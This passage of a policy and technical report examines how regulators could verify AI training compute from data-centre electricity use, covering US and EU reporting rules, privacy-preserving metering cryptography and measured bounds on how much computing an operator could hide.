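- The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October, would have EIA collect and publish the ownership and energy use of existing and proposed sites. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports.
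- The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require yearly reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from AI sites above 50 MW. The agency would publish them except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The EPA could impose a penalty only once a report was six months late.
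- The Clean Cloud Act would give the EPA and EIA authority to collect data centres' annual electricity consumption, as Offutt and Zhu (2026) describe.

Vindman's bill would help a compute regulator most because it would make site figures public and penalize false reporting. The 50 MW cutoff in the second bill would miss many sites that could perform more than 10^26 FLOP on current chips.

The objection that reporting is burdensome is weak for an annual form. EIA expects Form EIA-872 to take 12,200 hours across all respondents, or just under nine hours per form, which comes to about $830 at the agency's hourly rate. By comparison, a site drawing 1 MW all year would spend roughly $700,000 on electricity at $80 per MWh. Hourly reporting would cost more to set up, but large customers' meters already take readings at least every hour.

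Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A competitor who knew a site's hourly load could estimate how many chips it held and when a training run finished, and exact locations could help someone planning an attack. These are good reasons to limit who sees the data, but they do not justify keeping it from a regulator that can protect it. (Cryptographic reporting might let a company prove a fact about its energy use without revealing the underlying readings.)

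### Site reports in Europe and China

The European Union already has the kind of survey EIA is proposing. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which the Commission adopted under the Energy Efficiency Directive, covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Operators had to file their first reports by September 2024 and must now file by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection.

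Operators report total energy use and IT equipment energy use separately, so a verifier with access to a report would not have to assume a PUE. They also report installed IT power, floor area, water use and data traffic. The form includes a measure of server capacity, but this measure relies on a benchmark for general-purpose servers and does not convert into FLOP/s. The form does not cover which AI chips a site holds, the most useful fact for estimating computing from energy use.

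The 500 kW cutoff is well suited to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A site of that size full of H100s would need about two years to perform that much computation. With Rubin chips running at 8-bit precision, it could do so in less than three months. The reporting delay is as bad as in the American proposal. If a site trained a model in January 2026, the Commission would not learn the site's energy use until May 2027.

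The public sees only totals and averages for countries and the Union. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, as commercial information. Unlike CIPSEA, the regulation does not expressly forbid regulatory use. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, so sharing the data might not require sending it to another institution. But the regulation gives the AI Office no explicit right to the data, and an operator could argue that it had supplied the data only for energy policy. A sentence in a future revision could settle the matter. An obvious place for it would be the Commission's planned package on data-centre efficiency, which includes a scheme for rating individual sites.

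Compliance has also been poor. The Commission's assessment of the first round found that well under half of the expected data centres had reported, so a verifier can infer very little from a site's absence from the database.

China's Energy Conservation Law requires any organisation that uses the energy equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year to report its energy use annually to the local authorities. An organisation that used only electricity would reach this threshold at about 81 GWh a year at the standard heat-value conversion, or an average of 9.3 MW. Chinese officials could therefore obtain records for any company running a large AI site. A foreign verifier could see these records only if China agreed, and would have to decide whether to trust a report passed on by the state it was checking.

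### Comparing a model's compute with its energy

The AI Act requires developers to document both compute and energy for the same model. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the compute used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. The duty also covers models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, except open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore check a developer who declares a compute figure just under the threshold.

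The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. It has entries for training compute in FLOP, training energy in megawatt-hours, and training time in both calendar days and hardware days, broken down by type of chip. Hardware days are chip-hours divided by 24. Together with a chip's published specifications, these entries provide most of the inputs to the conversion formula.

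Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 GWh and H100 chips running at 16-bit precision. Under the assumptions used earlier, that much compute should take about 8.6 GWh, and 20 GWh would be enough for 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the threshold. The declared figures would match only if the chips had run at 17 percent utilisation. Poor software could explain the discrepancy, as could failed runs that the developer counted in the energy but not in the compute. The AI Office would have good reason to ask for the training logs.

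Comparing reported energy with reported compute has a serious flaw. When the energy consumption of a model is unknown, Annex XI lets the developer estimate it from the computing resources used, so the two figures will agree even if the compute figure is false. A developer that reported half its true FLOP count and calculated the energy from that number would pass the check. The AI Office should therefore first ask how the developer obtained the energy figure, and should not treat an estimate based on compute as evidence that the FLOP count is correct.

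Measured figures can also mislead if developers measure different things. By Epoch AI's factors, a whole site draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips. If one developer reported the chips' energy and another the whole site's, their figures for identical runs would differ by more than the gap in the example, even if both were accurate. The AI Act lets the Commission set a common method of measurement. For this purpose, the Commission should require metered energy for either the whole site or all the IT equipment, and make developers state which they report.

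Even a metered figure comes from the developer. To check it, the AI Office would need to compare it with the utility's records. For that it would need to know where and when the training took place, which Annex XI does not require the developer to state. If the run in the example lasted 60 days, 8.6 GWh would mean an average draw of 6 MW, and 20 GWh would mean 14 MW. Interval data from the right meter could distinguish the two if little else was running at the site.

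For many of the largest models, that meter is in the United States, so the European database would not include the site. The AI Office can still demand information from the developer, including its electricity records. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

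## Reporting electricity use without exposing the operator's business

A verifier usually needs much less data than a meter records. To find out whether a site stayed below an energy limit for 90 days, it needs only a yes or a no, but a meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes produces 8,640 readings in that time. Operators will resist sharing that much detail, but several methods can answer the verifier's question without disclosing every reading.

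### What load data reveal

A data centre's electricity use depends on how busy it is. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) treats a site's total consumption as commercially sensitive because it reflects the operator's business volume and profitability. Companies also avoid disclosing how much computing each service uses, because the figures could undermine their pricing.

Readings every 15 minutes reveal more than total consumption does. Suppose a site's draw rises from a steady 20 MW to 50 MW for 60 days, then drops back. A competitor could infer that a large job had run. If it knew that the site held H100s, it could also estimate that the job had used about 20,000 of them. The extra 43 GWh would be enough for about 4 × 10^25 operations at the efficiency assumed earlier. The competitor could then estimate the size of a possible new model before its developer announced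 it.

More frequent readings could reveal some of the developer's methods. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the training cadence varies with model size, the amount of data per step, the hardware and how the developer divides work among chips. A competitor could not read any of these directly from the power trace, but one with similar equipment might narrow them down.

Load data also show when a new building opens and how quickly it fills up, and a grid contract reveals planned expansion years ahead. With these data and an address, an attacker could work out which substation a site depends on and when it is running close to its limit.

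Households had a similar problem with smart meters, which can reveal when people eat, work or leave the house empty. Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss note in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid* that in 2009 the Dutch Senate stopped a law that would have made the meters compulsory, over privacy and human rights concerns. Cryptographers then developed ways to use the readings without disclosing them, and most of the advanced designs for data centres borrow from that work. A data centre has only a few main meters, so its operator can afford better hardware for each one, but the operator has far more to gain from a false reading than a household does.

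The table lists six designs, from the simplest to the most demanding. All of them assume that the meter is accurate and correctly connected.

| Design | What the verifier learns | Whom it must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility flags a site above a set level | That the site crossed the level, and when | The utility | Very low | Grid rules already sort customers by megawatts; a similar scheme exists on paper for AI cloud customers |
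| Utility releases group totals | The combined use of many customers | The utility | Very low | In use |
| Trusted body holds the raw data | The body's findings | That body | Staff and secure storage; a treaty may need a secure computing facility | In use for energy statistics; proposed for AI |
| Meter signs readings, auditor opens a sample | The readings in the sample | The meter's maker and installer | New meters and some software | Proposed for emissions trading, and for AI network traffic |
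| Zero-knowledge proof of a limit | Whether the total is within the limit | The meter's maker and installer | New meters and specialist software | Prototypes for households; proposed for data-centre emissions |
| Secure multi-party computation | One operator's total across utilities | Each utility to enter true figures | Software and an agreement among utilities | Tested on 100 household meters |

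### Reporting only that a site crossed a level

The utility can compare its billing data with a level that the regulator sets, and report only the customers above it. If that level were 20 MW, the report would contain only a name, an address and a date. The regulator would not learn whether the site drew 21 MW or 400 MW, or how its load varied from hour to hour. Reporting in steps, such as 20, 50, 100 and 200 MW, would show a site's rough size but reveal growth only when the site reached the next step.

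Utilities could flag energy use in the same way. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 10 GWh on Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, so the regulator might ask utilities to list every customer that used more than 10 GWh in any 90-day period. But that averages only 4.6 MW, so the list would include many factories and hospitals.

Reporting mainly requires a database query, since large customers already have interval meters. The verifier has to trust the utility, which did not build the AI model but may be reluctant to upset one of its biggest customers.

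Ansari describes a similar plan for AI by Egan and Heim, under which cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A utility's flag would be less precise because the utility does not know which chips its customer has, but it would also cover companies that use their own chips rather than a cloud provider's. For a state regulator that wants a list of sites to question, a utility flag is probably the best place to start.

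### Releasing totals for groups of customers

Utilities often publish energy data only for groups large enough to hide each member. A common American standard is the "15/15 rule", which regulators in Colorado and California have used. Under the rule, a utility may release a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15 percent of it.

Under this rule, a utility could include a 100 MW data centre only in a group that used at least 667 MW. Many utilities have no group that large, so they would have to withhold the total or leave the data centre out. If a utility did publish a total, a verifier could conclude only that a given site had used between 0 and 15 percent of it.

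Group totals can also leak information. If a utility publishes the total for 20 customers in one quarter, and for the same 20 plus a new data centre in the next, anyone can subtract the first total from the second to estimate the new site's use.

Differential privacy limits such leaks mathematically. The publisher adds random noise to each result so that any one customer's record has little effect on the result's probability. Changing one record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller value of the parameter ε gives more privacy.

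In the standard method, the average size of the noise is the largest amount that one customer could add to the total, divided by ε. Suppose the largest site draws 500 MW, or about 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and ε is 1. The published total will then be off by 4.4 TWh on average. The 403 American cloud data centres used about 82 TWh in a year, so the error in their total would be about 5 percent, which a grid planner could tolerate. But an average site in that group used only 0.2 TWh, so the same noise would be more than 20 times the figure the verifier wanted.

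Differential privacy ensures that a result hardly depends on any one customer, but a check on a named site has to depend on that site's data, so better statistics would not solve this problem. With ε at 1, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant sites can flag at most 2.7 percent of violators. Catching 90 percent of violators at the same false-alarm rate would require an ε of at least 4.5. Some results could then be 90 times as likely under one version of the site's record as under another, so little privacy would remain. Differential privacy is therefore a poor choice for enforcement, though it works well for publishing national or regional energy statistics.

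### Giving the raw data to a trusted body

A regulator, court-appointed expert or independent auditor can hold the full load data and release only its findings, such as whether a site's electricity use was consistent with the developer's declared compute. Unlike a utility that only sends a flag, the reviewer can ask follow-up questions and compare the load with the developer's training logs.

The law would have to let the body use the data for enforcement, so the body could not be a statistical agency bound by a pledge like CIPSEA's. The body would also need good security, since a single breach could expose every operator's records.

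Man and colleagues argue that hiring a third party to verify every report would be too expensive in their setting, where each cloud customer wants to know its share of a data centre's carbon emissions. But a compute regulator would check perhaps a few hundred sites, each with an electricity bill in the millions of dollars, so an auditor's fee would be a small expense.

Under a treaty, the main difficulty would be finding a body that rival states both trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests analysing sensitive data in a "trusted cluster", a small computing facility that both sides can secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes re-running parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but calls such infrastructure "a tall order".

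A simpler option is for inspectors to check the readings on site, under the supervision of the facility's owner, so that the raw data would never have to leave the building. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check device logs this way. The owner could also inspect a random sample of the measuring devices to make sure they did not collect or transmit anything else.

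Baker and colleagues warn that many technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or stress-tested. Reading logs on site needs less new technology than a trusted cluster, but inspectors would have to visit often enough to collect the logs before the devices overwrote them. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

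### Signed readings and random audits

A meter can make its readings harder to falsify by signing them. A digital signature is a number that a device calculates from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that device and has not changed since.

The operator can then publish a commitment to each reading. The commitment works like a sealed envelope. Others can't see the number inside (it is "hiding"), and the operator can't change the number later (it is "binding"). In an audit, the operator opens the commitments that the auditor selects and shows the meter's signed reading for each. A false commitment would not match its signed reading.

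*An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (2020) applies this approach to carbon emissions. Meters sign hourly data. Each firm keeps this data in a secure local store and publishes a commitment to its total. The verifier and the firm's country then jointly choose a random subset of firms to check, so neither can bias the selection.

The same approach could work for AI data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes it for network traffic. Devices on a data centre's outside connections would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later demand that the operator send the underlying data to a secure facility for checking.

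If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting the misreporting.

An energy audit would need far fewer checks, because hiding a meaningful amount of energy takes many false readings. At 50 MW, each 15-minute reading covers 12.5 MWh. Hiding a tenth of a 107 GWh training run would take at least 860 false readings out of 8,640. Fifty random checks would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one.

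Those 50 checks would also let the auditor estimate how much electricity the site used. If the load typically varied by 10 MW around its average, the mean of 50 random readings would usually be within 3 MW of that average. Random audits therefore hide the timing of the site's activity much better than its overall level.

The operator may also worry that the monitoring device will leak secrets. In the network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. An electricity meter could use the same safeguard, and the operator would have less to check because each reading is only a few bytes long. The network device has not been built yet, but its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

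### Proving that a site stayed within a limit

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Model-Free Privacy Preserving Power Flow Analysis in Distribution Networks* (2025), which uses such proofs for power grids, lists three requirements: a true statement must convince the verifier, a false one must not, and the verifier must learn nothing except that the statement is true.

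Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, developed a way to bill households without giving the supplier detailed electricity readings. A supplier would normally need those readings because electricity costs more at some times of day. In this scheme, the customer's own computer calculates the bill and proves that it is correct. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010) takes a similar approach. A regulator could adapt the method so that an operator proves it stayed within an energy limit.

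Suppose the limit, L, is 107 GWh over 90 days, about what a run of 10^26 FLOP takes on H100s at 16 bits. The check would work as follows:

1. The parties agree on two public numbers, g and h, in a form of arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number. Nobody may know which power of g gives h.
2. For each 15-minute interval i, the meter records the energy x_i in kilowatt-hours and picks a random number r_i. It calculates the commitment C_i = g^(x_i) × h^(r_i), known as a Pedersen commitment. The random number hides the reading.
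3. The meter signs each commitment together with its serial number. It gives the readings and random numbers to the operator, who sends the verifier only the signed commitments.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and makes sure that the serial numbers run from 1 to 8,640 with no gaps. This prevents the operator from leaving out high readings.
5. The verifier multiplies all the commitments together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is C = g^X × h^R, where X is the site's total energy and R is the sum of the random numbers. The verifier now has a commitment to the total without knowing the total.
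6. The verifier divides g^L by C. The result is a commitment to L − X, the amount of energy left under the limit.
7. The operator supplies a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two given values. Here it shows that L − X is between 0 and 2^32 − 1. The upper value is about 4.3 billion, so any compliant site's remainder fits easily below it.

The last step is necessary because the arithmetic has no negative numbers. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for tracing goods through supply chains, needs a range proof for the same reason. Combining commitments gives a commitment to the difference between two amounts, but does not show whether that difference is positive.

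For example, suppose the limit is 100 and the exponents wrap around at 1,009. Readings of 30, 40 and 20 leave 10 unused. If the last reading were 50 instead, the amount left would be −20, which wraps around to 989. A range proof that allows only numbers from 0 to 127 would work for 10 but not for 989.

To build a range proof, the operator can commit separately to each binary digit of the remainder. The operator then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together the digits make up the hidden remainder. Since 32 binary digits can't represent anything above 2^32 − 1, a remainder that has wrapped around will not fit. Newer methods, such as Bulletproofs, compress the proof. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), a Bulletproofs proof for a 64-bit number takes only 688 bytes, and a verifier can check it in 3.9 milliseconds.

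The rest of the calculation also takes little computing time. In 2010, Rial and Danezis could check about 28,000 readings a second on one processor core at the stronger of two security settings. At that speed, checking 90 days of readings would take a third of a second. The commitments would take up about 2.2 megabytes.

The meter needs little extra capacity. In Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, each reading takes 4 bytes, and a device outside the meter reconstructs the 256-byte commitments.

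The verifier would have to agree in advance which questions it may ask. If it could choose a new limit each time, it could keep halving the range of possible totals, and 27 answers would reveal the total to the nearest kilowatt-hour. But it should be able to check more than one fixed 90-day period, since a training run might begin in one period and end in the next. The operator could use the same commitments to supply a new proof each day, covering the previous 90 days.

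### When a yes-or-no answer is useful

This kind of proof is informative for only some sites. A limit of 107 GWh over 90 days is an average of 49.5 MW. A site that can't draw that much power will always pass, and the verifier could learn this from its grid connection. A site that runs steadily at 100 MW will always fail, whether it trains models or only serves customers. The proof is most useful for a site that has a large grid connection but is supposed to be mostly idle, for instance because a treaty has paused its work.

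The limit also has to suit the site's hardware, since 107 GWh is enough for about 10^27 operations on Rubin chips at 8 bits.

For most domestic regulators, a simpler version would be more useful. After the verifier multiplies the commitments, the operator reveals the total energy and the sum of the random numbers, and the verifier checks them against the product. Rial and Danezis use this method in their fast billing protocol, which needs no zero-knowledge proof. The regulator learns the 90-day total, which it needs anyway to estimate the site's computing, but doesn't learn when the site was busy. The total is still commercially sensitive, but the law can require a regulator to keep one figure confidential.

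The closest existing proposal for data centres comes from Man and colleagues, who want cloud companies to prove their carbon emissions to customers. A smart meter would sign its readings, the meter's manufacturer would certify the meter's key, and an outside authority would certify the manufacturer. The cloud company would then prove that it had calculated a customer's emissions from genuine readings, without disclosing the readings or the site's total consumption.

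Man and colleagues hide more than a compute regulator would need to. Their proof conceals even the identity of the electricity supplier, so it has to check all the signatures inside the proof, which takes much more computation. Their example covers a single meter reading, and they acknowledge that a proof covering many readings and customers soon becomes impractical to compute. A regulator that already knows which meter belongs to which site can check the signatures openly and avoid most of this cost. (Their scheme also leaves the emissions from training AI models for future work.)

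The operator has to trust the meter as well. Rial and Danezis point out that whoever supplies the meter could rig its random numbers and later use them to open all the commitments. This risk matters most under a treaty, where the verifier might supply its own meter. Rial and Danezis describe a version that prevents this by having the customer (here, the operator) choose the random numbers, though it requires more complex proofs.

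Ansari lists privacy-preserving verification among the methods that treaty proposals depend on but that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. For a simple limit on metered energy, the obstacle seems to be a lack of certified meters and agreed rules more than the cryptography, which has been good enough since about 2010.

### Adding up one operator's sites across utilities

A developer might use several sites, each below an energy limit, to train one model above a compute threshold. If those sites buy power from different utilities, no single utility can see the total.

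The operator knows the readings from all its sites. If the meters all sign compatible commitments to those readings, the operator can combine the commitments and prove that the total is within a limit, as it would for one site. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss extend private billing to customers who receive readings from several meters. But the verifier would depend on the operator to include every site.

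Secure multi-party computation lets the utilities supply the total instead. It allows several parties to calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another their own data. Garcia and Jacobs designed an early version that lets the households in a neighbourhood add up their electricity use without disclosing individual figures. Kursawe and colleagues later developed more efficient versions.

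In the simplest of these, each pair of participants shares a secret number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose an operator's sites use 40 GWh from utility A, 70 GWh from B and 25 GWh from C. The shared numbers are 200 for A and B, 111 for A and C, and 72 for B and C:

- A reports 40 + 200 + 111 = 351.
- B reports 70 − 200 + 72 = −58.
- C reports 25 − 111 − 72 = −158.

The shared numbers cancel out when the verifier adds the three reports, leaving the true total of 135 GWh. The sites together exceeded 107 GWh, although no single site did. In practice, the shared numbers are random and wrap around at 2^32, so the verifier can't learn anything about a site's electricity use from its report alone.

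This method fails for a round if any participant doesn't report, because the others' figures are then useless. If A and B shared their data and learned the total, they could work out C's figure. The utilities would also have to know which of their customers belong to the operator, which is difficult if the operator buys power through several subsidiaries. A utility could enter a false figure, although some versions would make that harder by using commitments signed by the meters.

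This design has had the most realistic test of the cryptographic designs. In *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, Defend and Kursawe tested it on 100 household meters with a manufacturer and a Dutch utility. In a group of 50 meters, masking one reading took about a tenth of a second, and the load on the meter's processor rose from 30.02 to 30.11 percent. In the full system, the length of one message limited each group to 27 meters, which would be more than enough for the utilities that serve one AI developer.

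Persuading the industry was harder. Defend and Kursawe spent much more time on marketing than on the tests, and their first breakthrough came when they explained the method with Lego bricks. They also got a private billing protocol to run on a meter, but left it out of the larger test, partly because they struggled to find a strong use for it. Compute regulation might be such a use, but utilities in different states would still need a common data format and a legal duty to take part.

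### Power the meter did not see

A mathematically valid proof can still understate a site's electricity use if the meter doesn't record all of it. If a 100 MW site generates 60 MW of its own power, as in the earlier example, the utility's meter records only 86 GWh in 90 days. The operator can honestly prove that this reading is below 107 GWh, even though the site has used 216 GWh.

None of the six designs checks that the readings it protects or processes are complete. In *Zero-Knowledge Verification of Transaction Guides for P2P Energy Trading in Distribution Networks*, Kim (2026) uses an 806-byte proof to show that a utility has correctly calculated its guidance for local electricity trades. The proof does not establish that the underlying grid data are authentic, which Kim leaves to a separate registration process. Man and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for data centres, where an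 operator might leave out a meter or use a reading from the wrong site.

Even complete power readings do not show what the computers did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the operator can't forge the readings and that it ran the computing it declared. To check that declaration, the verifier needs another method besides the power meter, such as re-running part of the declared work.

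Independent checks can help find some of the electricity that the readings miss. One protocol by Kursawe and colleagues compares the combined readings of many customers with the reading of a meter further up the line. A large difference could reveal a faulty or bypassed meter, but not a generator on the customer's side of the meter. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden cables and unmetered generators by inspecting the site and comparing its recorded power with its cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output.

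Man and colleagues would also tie the proof to a company's audited accounts by showing that its payments to suppliers match the energy it reports. For a compute regulator, the accounts should include payments for fuel as well as electricity, to cover on-site generation.

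## Estimating how much computing a site has done

After correcting a site's energy total for cooling and on-site generation, a verifier can try to estimate the number of operations by reversing the earlier conversion. Wasil and colleagues expected this to give a reasonable approximation, and it can when the operator shares honest details of its work. The estimate is much less certain when the operator may be hiding something, because the energy needed per operation varies widely and the operator controls most of the factors that affect it.

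### Why the same energy can pay for different amounts of computing

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this variation on the NVIDIA A100, a chip two generations older than Blackwell, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026, revised November). They repeatedly multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers), the calculation that makes up most of AI training. Each multiplication took the same number of operations, but the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. At those rates, 1 kWh could power anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

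Number format made the most difference. With everything else held constant, an operation on 32-bit numbers took 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit numbers. Newer chips also support 4-bit numbers, which may widen the range. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a Blackwell chip drew about 46 watts in tests with 8-bit numbers and 16.75 watts with 4-bit ones.

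The energy a chip uses also depends on the numbers it processes. A chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying the same value repeatedly takes less energy than multiplying values that keep changing. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100 drew about 239 watts when every entry in a matrix was the same and 398 watts when the entries were random. The chip ran only 4 percent slower with random entries. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites another A100 experiment in which different data changed the power by almost 40 percent but left the running time the same to the microsecond. A verifier therefore couldn't correct for the data by timing the job. In the measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, changing only the data altered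 the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88.

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than using it in a calculation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) puts the H100's energy use at 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit it moves from memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 187 pJ, as much as 360 operations. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so the energy spent fetching it hardly matters. In the A100 tests, moving the data further from the processor added only 4 percent.

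Other workloads spend most of their time waiting for memory. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, trained small language models on an A100 chip while varying the batch size, the number of text samples the chip processes at once. With one sample, the chip averaged 0.4 percent of its peak computing rate and drew 189 watts. With 128, it averaged 28.1 percent and drew 307 watts, so it computed about 70 times as fast while drawing 1.6 times the power.

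Voltage has a smaller effect on the energy per operation, which rises with the square of the voltage. A chip adjusts its voltage along with its clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock speed on the machine they used, so they estimated from device physics that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

An electricity meter records none of these details. Its reading also reflects every operation the chip executes, whereas developers usually count only the operations the model's mathematics requires. For large matrices, this difference is typically a few percent.

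### An upper limit on hidden computing

Kimpson and colleagues define the hidden-compute bound, β, as an upper limit on how much undeclared computing an operator could run without the energy total looking suspicious. They express β as a fraction of the machine's capacity, which is the most operations it could perform in the same period using the number format of the declared work.

As noted earlier, this approach takes for granted an accurate meter and an operator that really ran the work it declared.

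Suppose the declared work could plausibly have used any amount of energy between a low and a high estimate. The verifier has no grounds for suspicion unless the reading exceeds the high estimate. But if the work used only the low estimate, the difference could have powered hidden operations. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead, the power it draws apart from computing, adds to this unexplained energy. Dividing the total unexplained energy by the least energy a hidden operation could take gives the largest number of hidden operations it could have powered.

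The formula uses four quantities:

- **Declared utilisation (h)** is the declared work as a fraction of the machine's capacity.
- **The slope (s)** is the uncertainty in the energy per declared operation, divided by the least energy per hidden operation.
- **The overhead term (b)** is the uncertainty in the overhead power, divided by the power the machine would need to run hidden operations at its declared-format peak rate.
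- **The capacity ratio (γ)** is the machine's peak speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

The spare energy can pay for hidden work equal to sh + b of the machine's capacity. This amount rises with h, because more declared work brings more uncertainty about its energy. But the hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, so the hidden work can be at most (1 − h)γ. The bound is whichever limit is lower:

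β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

The operator chooses how much work to declare, so a cautious verifier should use the highest value that β can take. That occurs where the two limits are equal, at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ). Substituting this into either limit gives:

maximum β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

### The A100 figures

To measure the uncertainty in the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues ran their matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data pattern and memory location. The energy used ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ per operation. When they assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrowed to 1.10–2.19 pJ.

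The overhead estimate uses the chip's idle power, which measured between 62.9 and 96.2 watts across five idle states, such as before any program had started and just after a heavy job. With a possible meter error of 5 percent either way, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

The minimum energy per hidden operation was harder to measure because a chip draws power even when idle. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would attribute this background power to the hidden work and overstate the energy it needs. Instead, the researchers kept the period at 10 seconds and the declared 16-bit work constant, then added different amounts of 8-bit work. Energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ per added operation. They used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, to avoid underestimating how much work an operator could hide.

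An A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. The inputs are therefore:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion operations a second), or about 0.26
- γ = 2

The maximum is 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2), or 1.16, at a declared utilisation of 42 percent. The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the one that defines the machine's capacity.

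One A100 running at its 16-bit peak for a day would perform about 2.7 × 10^19 operations. If its operator declared 42 percent of that, the energy used by the declared work would be uncertain by about 3.4 kWh, and the overhead by another 1 kWh. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that 4.4 kWh could power 3.1 × 10^19 hidden operations, nearly three times the declared amount. The table shows how this limit changes with the amount of declared work.

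| Declared utilisation | Hidden-compute bound (β) | Most hidden operations in a day on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 2.1 × 10^19 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 3.1 × 10^19 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The meter is most useful when a chip is supposed to be idle. Without a meter, the verifier could not rule out that a supposedly idle A100 had done 8-bit work equal to twice its 16-bit capacity. The meter lowers that limit to 0.26 times the 16-bit capacity. At 80 percent declared utilisation, the meter does not lower the limit, because the chip's lack of free time alone determines it.

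Ordinary training falls in the range where the bound is loose. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that 608 training jobs on NVIDIA H100s averaged about 25 percent utilisation. At the 40 percent assumed earlier for a well-run job, the A100 bound would be 1.11, close to its maximum. However, these figures overstate the chips' free time, because a job at 40 percent utilisation usually occupies its chips for much more than 40 percent of the day, including time they spend waiting.

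The formula also assumes the lowest energy for the declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy per hidden operation, which may not be physically possible at the same time. To test how much undeclared work could go unnoticed in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy. One job in each pair also contained undeclared work. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a declared utilisation of about 22 percent, where the formula gives a limit of 0.72.

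The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity. Even at the lower figure, an operator could hide about 1.1 × 10^19 operations per chip per day.

### What further checks would achieve

A verifier could lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table below adds one condition to those above it.

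| Condition | Maximum bound | Most hidden operations in a day on one A100 | Can a verifier meet it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meter is accurate, and the declared work ran in its stated number format | 1.16 | 3.1 × 10^19 | Only with a separate method of checking the work |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed and voltage | 0.34 | 9.2 × 10^18 | No |
| Any hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as a tested AI workload | 0.071 | 1.9 × 10^18 | No, this is an assumption |
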